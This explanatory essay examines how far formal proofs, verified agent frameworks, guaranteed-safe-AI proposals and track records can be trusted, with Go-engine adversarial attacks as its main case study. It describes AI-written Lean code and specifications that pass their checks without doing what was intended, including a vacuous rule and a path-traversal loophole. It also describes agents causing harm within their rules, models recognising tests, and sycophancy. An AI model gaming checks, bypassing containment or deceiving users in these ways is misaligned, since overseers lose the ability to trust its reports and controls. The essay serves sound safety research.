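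Readers of Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem had to study about 200 of its 60,000 lines. Alpöge's proof is nearly 300 times as long, but its main statement is two lines. A longer proof takes more computing to check, but people don't have to read more of it.

The short statement is slightly misleading because it depends on a large library. The exported challenge contains 51,692 declarations, Lean's term for definitions, theorems and axioms. Nobody reread all of them in November. People relied on them because Mathlib's contributors had reviewed them and many other projects use them every day, much as Gonthier relied on a widely used processor and compiler.

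### A certified theorem that nobody could explain

When the proof was certified, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end, but people could still use the theorem. Thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. Volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

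The events of that day also showed that a readable proof is not guaranteed to be correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models.

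Mathematicians want to understand proofs for other reasons, such as finding new methods they can use elsewhere. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and placed the Lean-only proof last.

People began trying to understand the proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates its main difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, also reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and then reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but neither exposition yet gives a complete explanation of why the theorem is true.

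### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

Most AI proofs come with a written argument, and readers may assume that a Lean check covers it. OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI proved that a smooth solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared parts of the two and found that those parts did not correspond.

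They illustrate the problem using a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without being asked to, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

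One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper concerns an equation whose solution is less smooth than its input. The lemma requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves less than the paper states. The difference comes from how the two proofs sum an infinite series, whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean code.

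A second mismatch is in the bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound also depends on another, and neither can easily replace the other. The paper cites a known theorem here, but the Lean proof does not use it.

Bastounis and colleagues blame the way success is tested. The AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing checks whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one to pass.

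They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The two mismatches are real but fairly modest, and a human mathematician might make similar changes when formalising a paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. That result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is little evidence of how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its Lean code.

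Their warning about the written text is still sound. OpenAI has retracted three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. A Lean proof of the main theorem would not necessarily have exposed such an error in the text, since the AI system could have corrected it in the Lean proof without telling anyone. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing the Lean proof and withholding the written version.

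The same could happen with an AI system that gives a checked answer and an explanation. The check may be valid even if the explanation describes reasoning other than what produced the answer, and anyone who used the explanation to predict the system's next answer could be misled.

### What would replace the statement for a safe model?

Suppose that someone wanted to certify a language model in the way the communities certified Alpöge's proof. The formal statement could be even shorter than Riemann's:

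```
def ModelIsSafe : Prop :=
  ∀ x : Input, Acceptable x (model x)
```

This means that for every input x, the model's response to x is acceptable. The definition of `model` would be enormous but exact. `Acceptable` has the same role here as `riemannZeta` in the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has defined it, in Mathlib or elsewhere.

A comparator could check that a proof used the same definition of `Acceptable` as the challenge, but not whether the definition was any good. The comparator's documentation describes what can go wrong when the solver has to fill in a definition. Suppose the solver must give an answer, true or false, and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The solver can give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for all such solutions.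 A developer who wrote the definition of `Acceptable` for its own model would have the same freedom as the solver.

People also have more to vet when a claim concerns real software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the software and describe how the processor behaves. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Its task was easier because cryptographers had already defined properties such as forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key.

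A successful proof of safety also wouldn't suggest that the definition of `Acceptable` was right. Proving the classification of finite simple groups did suggest that its list was right, because a missing group would make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But leaving a danger out of `Acceptable` makes the safety claim weaker and easier to prove.

A definition that served the role of Mathlib's statement for AI models would need some of the history that made that statement trustworthy. People with no stake in the model's success would have to write the definition before anyone tried to prove that the model met it. They could test it on known cases, as Loeffler and Stoll's project tested the zeta function, checking that it rejected the responses that caused past accidents and allowed ordinary useful ones. Some test cases would be harder to agree on than the value of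 ζ(2), because reasonable people disagree about whether a model should answer some medical or political questions. They might agree more easily on a narrower rule, such as that an AI agent must never delete a customer's records without permission, but someone would still have to define "permission".

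## Proving limits on what an AI agent can do

Nobody has defined "acceptable" for everything an AI system might do, but some rules about its actions, such as "read only the files in this folder", are as exact as the IEEE 754 rule for division. Moon and Varshney (2026) proved in *Containment Verification* that an AI agent would follow this rule whatever output its model produced, given some assumptions about the software around the model.

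A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers add ordinary software, an *agentic framework*, which works out what action the text specifies and carries it out. For example, if the model outputs a command to delete a file, the framework performs the deletion. Moon and Varshney therefore proved their result about the framework rather than the model. They compare this to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity if the operators lose control.

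### The reading rule

Moon and Varshney worked with PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. In their version the model can choose among four types of action, and the framework enforces three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if it is in the workspace, a folder that the operator has chosen.
- The agent may use a tool only if it is on an approved list.
- The agent must stop after a set number of steps.

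The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The code represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any action, so the proof must hold for every action at every step, including any that a hostile and very capable model would choose.

For the reading rule, the framework keeps a list of the files it has read, and we want to prove that every file on the list is in the workspace:

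1. At the start the list is empty, so the claim is true.
2. If the model requests a file in the workspace, the framework reads it and adds it to the list. The claim stays true.
3. If the model requests a file anywhere else, the framework refuses and the list doesn't change.
4. No other type of action changes the list.

The claim therefore stays true however many steps the agent takes. It is an invariant, like the ones Intel's engineers used for dividers, but it was much easier to find because the framework is simple. The proof covers every request the model could choose, so it still holds if a more capable model chooses its requests more cleverly.

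### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple one that states what it should do and a detailed one that follows how it works. In both, an action *a* takes the framework from a state *s* to a new state *s′* and produces an event *e*, such as reading a file. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that every step must satisfy. The theorem makes two assumptions:

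- In the simple description, every step satisfies the policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
- The detailed description *refines* the simple one. They start in matching states, and for every step the detailed one takes, the simple one can take a matching step with the same action. Whenever the simple step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed step.

We prove the theorem by taking any run of the detailed description and building the matching run of the simple one, step by step. The first assumption guarantees that each simple step satisfies the policy, and the second guarantees that the detailed steps then satisfy it too. Dafny confirmed both assumptions for PocketFlow in at most a few seconds for each path through the agent.

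The theorem applies to a running agent only if the agent can affect the outside world solely through the framework's listed actions, an assumption called *effect exclusivity*. If a bug in Python or the operating system gave the agent another way to open files, it could read a forbidden file even though the proof was still valid. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well. The guarantee also depends on Dafny, its compiler and the policy itself being correct.

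Even a policy this short can leave a loophole. The published version tests whether a file's path starts with the name of the workspace. If the workspace is `/work`, the path `/work/../private/keys` passes, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads to a file outside the workspace. Unless the software resolves such shortcuts before it applies the test, the agent could read private keys without breaking the rule as written.

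### A rule that protected nothing

Writing specifications and proofs by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models write them. They tried this on two agents and checked the results automatically in three ways. The Dafny code had to be well-formed, and two deliberately spoiled versions of the proof had to fail.

One of the agents looked up documents and was supposed to open only approved ones. The template for its specification had no entry for documents, and the closest match was a list of tool calls, paired with a list of approved tools. When the AI could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be approved was then trivially true, because there were no calls to check. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, even though no rule limited which documents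 the agent could open.

When the AI could not see the code, it recorded each opened document as a tool call, so there was something to check against the rule. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen. This would catch rules that can never apply, but not a rule that covers only some dangers.

### Two bugs in lean-zip

Verified software can also fail in parts that the proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

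In April 2026 a programmer had Claude search lean-zip for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. *Fuzzing* programs, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, ran lean-zip about 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post about the experiment, reports no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because programs of this type have a long history of them. The search did find two bugs.

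The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. That code read the size of the contents from the file's header without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this code, so the crash didn't contradict any theorem.

The second bug was in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime sets aside *n* + 24 bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2^64 − 1, so if a header gives a size of 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data than that into the space, overwriting adjacent memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this flaw.

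The theorem about compressing and decompressing was true throughout, but it applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker would supply a file made some other way. By itself, the theorem would even be true of a "compressor" that left every file unchanged.

A verified agentic framework could fail in the same two ways. Its policy might not cover a dangerous action, or there might be a fault in Python, the operating system or the hardware it runs on, which nobody has proved correct.

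### What a rule about actions cannot express

Moon and Varshney's method works for conditions on the action, its details, the resulting event and the state of the system. They argue that these conditions cover many of the most serious dangers from agents, including unauthorised payments, deleted databases, stolen model weights and tampering with monitoring.

They also exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from the proof's scope, because judging them means interpreting the model's words. The proof does not cover timing, side channels or hardware faults either. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the framework can prove only that the agent runs commands.

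Suppose an agent is allowed to send messages only to a company's own staff. The framework can check the address of every message, but if the agent tells the accounts department that an invoice is genuine, the framework cannot check whether that is true.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about harm has to cover what happens after an action leaves the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to do this with three components:

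- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the roads, the weather and other road users. The specification would require the car to drive lawfully and avoid collisions. The verifier would prove that the car meets these requirements, or at least give a reliable upper limit on the probability that it violates them. While the car was driving, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a simpler backup system if they did not.

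The case for this approach starts with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about a system that can recognise them and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering, which came to rely on theory as well as experience. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

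A safety proof can still provide a guarantee when the world model is imperfect. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The true probability may be higher, but an agent that works for months would need an extremely accurate model to get a useful guarantee.

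### Trying to define serious harm

An exact specification of "cause no serious harm" can't require that nobody suffers a serious injury after the agent acts, because someone somewhere is always being seriously injured.

We could instead require that nobody suffers a serious injury they would have escaped if the agent had done nothing. This version depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. It also forbids helping a surgeon plan an operation that saves most patients and kills a few. If we allowed small risks, we would have to estimate the probability of every injury that might follow from the action and decide what probability is acceptable. We would also have to decide whether losing a home or a reputation counts as an injury.

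More careful definitions use theories of cause and effect, but they still need a model of what causes what. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. "Stop taking those tablets" could save a patient who is allergic to them and kill one who depends on them, so a framework that covers only the chatbot's words cannot determine whether the advice is harmful.

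The harm also happens outside the system, through other people's decisions, possibly years later. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same laboratory instructions can serve both harmless and dangerous experiments, and that someone can divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

Even if people knew all the consequences, they would still disagree about what the specification should be, because they have different values. Some patients want to hear that their illness is probably fatal and others don't, and their families may disagree with them. Song and colleagues think such disagreement cannot be eliminated, but they note that societies have accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. A vote could produce an exact rule, but people who lost might still think it permitted serious harm.

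Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of complaints. A proxy works less well once a system optimises against it, since an agent could reduce complaints by discouraging people from making them. Song and colleagues report a similar effect in chatbots, where training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.

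Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a rule that the AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids having to predict the advice's consequences, but it requires a reliable way to find out what a model believes, which nobody has for large neural networks.

### Can anyone model people well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantial. Their basic objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody has a good enough description of people, living cells or most of the physical world.

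In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds used biology as an example. Scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so proving which DNA is safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. Engineers call this a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. Suppose a pedestrian is ten metres from the path of a car that will pass in two seconds. If the model allows the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres a second, the pedestrian can cover at most six metres in that time. The car will therefore pass safely, and this can be proved without a theory of what pedestrians want.

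This answer works well for cars but much less well for conversation. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology. If we cautiously assume that any message might lead a listener to do anything, we cannot prove that even "good morning" is harmless. A more useful model would have to rule out some reactions for every possible listener, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that.

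Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and an advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong. The second is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models of the world are possible. This reply seems weaker, because a swindler needs to understand only one victim well enough for one plan to work, while a proof of safety has to cover every victim and every plan.

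Hatfield-Dodds also commented on Ammann's post, calling the proposal "vaporware" and arguing that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The point about monitors is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when that model no longer fits. Intel's engineers did much the same when they turned the assumptions behind their proofs into tests. The charge of vaporware was harder to dismiss in early 2025, when supporters had few demonstrations. Moon and Varshney have since demonstrated a working method, but it succeeds partly because it needs no model of anything outside the computer.

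### The position of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. Contributors included Dalrymple and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Song and colleagues included guaranteed safety among the priorities, and noted that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions. But they judged that current methods could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems would behave.

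They were more hopeful about proving that AI-written code, or the software that contains an AI system, meets a precise specification. Containment verification is an example of this work. AI systems have become far better at writing proofs since the conference, which makes such projects much cheaper. This improvement also removes much of the difficulty Dalrymple and colleagues expected with the verifier, but not with the world model or the specification.

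### Would a set of narrow rules be enough?

Supporters of formal methods can accept all this and still argue that nobody needs a definition of harm. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, argued this in reply to Hatfield-Dodds's example of DNA. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a *gatekeeper* between the AI system and the DNA synthesis machine would refuse everything else. The gatekeeper would only have to compare each sequence with the list, because the board would already have judged which sequences are safe.

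Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides in advance whether the program will ever perform one forbidden operation. Even for a rule this narrow, no gatekeeper, however well engineered, can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it found one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November.

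This doesn't undermine Moon and Varshney's result, because their framework doesn't rely on predicting what the model will do. It checks each request as it is made and blocks the forbidden ones. A gatekeeper that must judge programs in advance can approve only those of a simple type known to be safe, so it will reject some harmless ones.

Pérez-Acle's experiments also show that a check's reliability depends heavily on whether someone is trying to beat it. Of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every unsafe program that Pérez-Acle could identify. But someone can write a program that obtains the gatekeeper's verdict and then does the opposite. Every gatekeeper that answered before the time limit was wrong about the program written against it.

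Some claims of impossibility are stronger than their proofs support. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes that no verifier can certify all acceptable behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. Its theorem shows only that a verifier cannot prove both that an act follows the rule and that the act is highly complex. The difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. For example, we can check that a million-digit number is even by looking at its last digit, however complicated the rest of the number is.

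Even a rule that sounds as narrow as "never reveal the password" is hard to enforce. On Pérez-Acle's definition, a program keeps a secret if it would publish exactly the same things whatever value the secret had. Checking this means comparing two runs, but a framework that monitors an agent observes only one. The framework could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as barring the agent from sending anything once it has read the password. That would keep the secret but also prevent a lot of useful work.

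The larger problem is that an agent can often do harm without breaking any of the rules:

| Exact rule | Harmful conduct that obeys it |
|---|---|
| Read files only in the workspace | Giving the user a false summary of a file |
| Pay only approved suppliers | Paying the same invoice ten times |
| Send messages only to colleagues | Persuading a colleague to forward a secret |
| Use only approved tools | Using an approved compiler to build malware |
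| Stop after 100 steps | Deleting the customer records in step one |

Better rules would prevent some of these. The framework can keep a running total of payments and forbid deletions. Each new rule is as exact as the old ones, so adding rules can keep improving safety. But adding rules about actions does not help with the false summary or the persuasion, which depend on what words mean and how people react.

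Narrow rules are still worth having. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in AI, security and government what mattered most for AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third, and formal verification of security properties to prevent specific acts, such as unauthorised removal of data, came ninth. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise recommend starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

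Rules of this kind are enough when harm can happen only through actions they control. A synthesiser that nobody can bypass roughly meets this condition, provided that the board's list is right. A general assistant does not, because people use it for what it tells them. For example, an agent under PocketFlow's three rules that can also talk to its user could say that the backups are out of date and should be deleted, and the user might then delete them by hand.

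## Superhuman Go engines that lose to simple attacks

When nobody can specify exactly what a system should do in every situation, people usually rely on its track record. Chess and Go engines have some of the best track records of any AI systems. Professionals study with them, and commentators quote their evaluations. Yet in 2022 researchers beat the strongest public Go engine in almost every game, using a strategy that amateurs can beat.

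### How engines earned trust

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine the winner, so people can measure an engine's strength by having it play many games. The engine ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, beat ELF OpenGo.

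An engine's evaluation of an unfinished game is harder to check, but some games have tables of exact results. To build one for chess endings, a program marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move and then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When the program can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Such tables now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, and researchers have compared engines' moves with them.

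Comparing a program's moves with exact answers can show that it is weaker than its reputation. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study that used a perfect-play database for Awari, a game of seeds and pits. Two leading programs, assumed to be almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

Go has far too many positions for a complete table. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the largest fully solved board is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. On bigger boards, an engine can only estimate. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, includes Go positions that its developers checked with repeated engine searches, and calls this "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play".

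KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search tries the suggested moves, evaluates the resulting positions with the same network, and chooses a move. Each step of the search is called a *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how much the engine searches. KataGo learns by playing against itself and adjusting the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the player who won.

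### An opponent trained on a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

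The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

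They repeated the training against the patched version and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary makes a small group that is safe from capture and leads KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

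The adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo were as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but the search still relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The adversary loses to amateurs. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

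Nobody fully understands the mistake. Wu suggested that the network had learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for loops. For example, if the network kept a running total from stone to stone, it could go around a ring and count the same liberties twice, making the ring look safer than it is. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether this is the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems of a similar kind.

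### One flaw in many engines

Although the adversary had trained only against KataGo, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player at its level would have no realistic chance against either engine.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in ordinary play, but with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour, as 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. The two bots ran different versions of KataGo, but the contrast still suggests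 how much Pelrine gained from knowing the flaw.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other engines with the same weakness, including Sai, Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt. These engines can all misjudge a position that contains a ring of stones, so their agreement about it is not independent confirmation, even though different teams built them. They were all trained by self-play and, as far as anyone knows, use the same type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

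### Three attempted defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this defence and two others would work against new adversaries.

- The first defence was KataGo's own, which starts a small share of its practice games from ring positions that people have prepared by hand.
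- The second was an arms race. Over nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- The third replaced the network with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team wanted to know whether the old design had caused the flaw.

New attacks beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
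|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

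In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, Wu noted that the rule makes no difference in almost all positions, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn when it does.

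The defences gave some protection. The long ring almost stopped working once the defender searched more, and the winning attacks needed more training than they would have against an undefended engine. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, but in the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. After nine rounds, KataGo still could not reliably recognise the danger in a ring of another shape, as a person who has seen a few rings can.

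Later work is more encouraging but has not settled the matter. In 2025 Ju and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network. They started 720 games from 24 openings that already contained rings, and the original adversary won 23.9% of them, compared with 70.4% against an older design. They did not train a new adversary against their network, which is the test the other defences failed. KataGo now has a transformer network too, and AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here*, promises customers of its analysis service fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But earlier versions showed that better play in ordinary fights is not evidence of better play around rings. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of ring positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

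### What a record of wins measures

KataGo trained by playing against itself, which can leave a mistake uncorrected if both sides make it. If both wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither will try to capture it, and the mistake will rarely lose either side a game. Before 2022 there were good reasons to expect that such a strong engine would have no easily exploited weakness. Its opponent in training was always trying to beat it, and an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

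Wang and colleagues also knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw, although thousands of people had used KataGo for three years. A record of ordinary games can miss such a flaw because it estimates the engine's average chance of losing from a position it should win, weighted by how often each position comes up. An opponent who searches for weaknesses looks among the positions it can bring about for the one where that chance is highest, however rarely it comes up in ordinary games.

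Suppose that ordinary play produces a dangerous ring in one game in a million, and that the engine then loses nine times out of ten. It would lose fewer than one game in a million because of rings, and 10,000 ordinary games would have a 99% chance of containing no ring. An opponent who could force a ring in every game would win 90% of them. Playing more ordinary games would make the average more precise but barely change what we know about this opponent. Engineers likewise assume that future use will resemble past use when they apply the statistics of failure-free operation to software with a clean record.

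Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to the engine AlphaGo in 2017, drew a similar conclusion. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said in a livestream that pretending to be a hopeless player can now beat top engines and would have beaten AlphaGo too. This is a remark rather than a test, and AlphaGo has long since been retired. But AlphaGo's 3–0 win is not evidence against his claim, because Ke did not play that way in those games.

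A deliberate search for weaknesses is better evidence about the worst case, but only when it succeeds. If an adversary wins, the engine is at least that exploitable, but an adversary that fails may have had too little training. Each of the defended engines looked safe until somebody trained another adversary. Such a search is also easy to run in Go, because the rules determine exactly when an attack has worked and the engine plays the same way in a test as in a match. With a language model, it may be unclear whether an attack has worked, and the model may behave differently in tests than in use.

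### Why analysts can still use KataGo

Players who use KataGo to review their games can reasonably discount this weakness, because their positions come from games in which both players were trying to win by ordinary means and neither steered play towards a ring of stones. KataGo's average performance is the right measure for these players, and it is superb.

Researchers rely on KataGo in the same way. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats KataGo's evaluations as the truth when checking what a language model writes about Go. The positions come from games that people had submitted to stronger players for review, so the language model does not influence which positions KataGo evaluates. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position, and found that the measurements stayed stable when the search increased from 20 visits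 to 200. This is a useful consistency check, but a mistake built into the network could be just as stable.

The reply needs one qualification, because a position can be extraordinary without anyone attacking the engine. In the famous problem 120 of a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, more than a dozen stones appear to be one move from capture but cannot safely be taken. Wu calls an engine trained only on normal play "basically hopeless" at it. After a week of training on this one problem, KataGo found moves that Wu had not seen in any earlier analysis. The effect is milder on the 9-by-9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines KataGo had judged to be draws were still judged draws after two more years of work, but its judgments of some side variations changed a lot.

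### When an AI system has the same protection

A good record is reasonable evidence that an AI system will be reliable on similar inputs when the source of those inputs does not respond to the system's mistakes. This is true of models that forecast rain or transcribe old parish registers. Unprecedented weather or terrible handwriting may still cause errors, but neither is produced to exploit the model's weaknesses.

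Spam filters and public chatbots do not have this protection. Spammers rewrite their messages until some get through, and some chatbot users want answers that the developers have tried to prevent. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), attacks that adapted to a language model generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of hostile prompts. An agent that reads emails and web pages is exposed even if its owner is careful, because strangers write much of what it reads. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which automates attacks on such agents, the most resistant defences restricted where the details of an action could come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

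Keeping a system secret protects it less than it seems to. Pelrine learned the ring attack from games against one engine and used it on another, and the attack also worked on engines whose code is not public. Someone could similarly develop an attack on an open language model and try it on a closed one.

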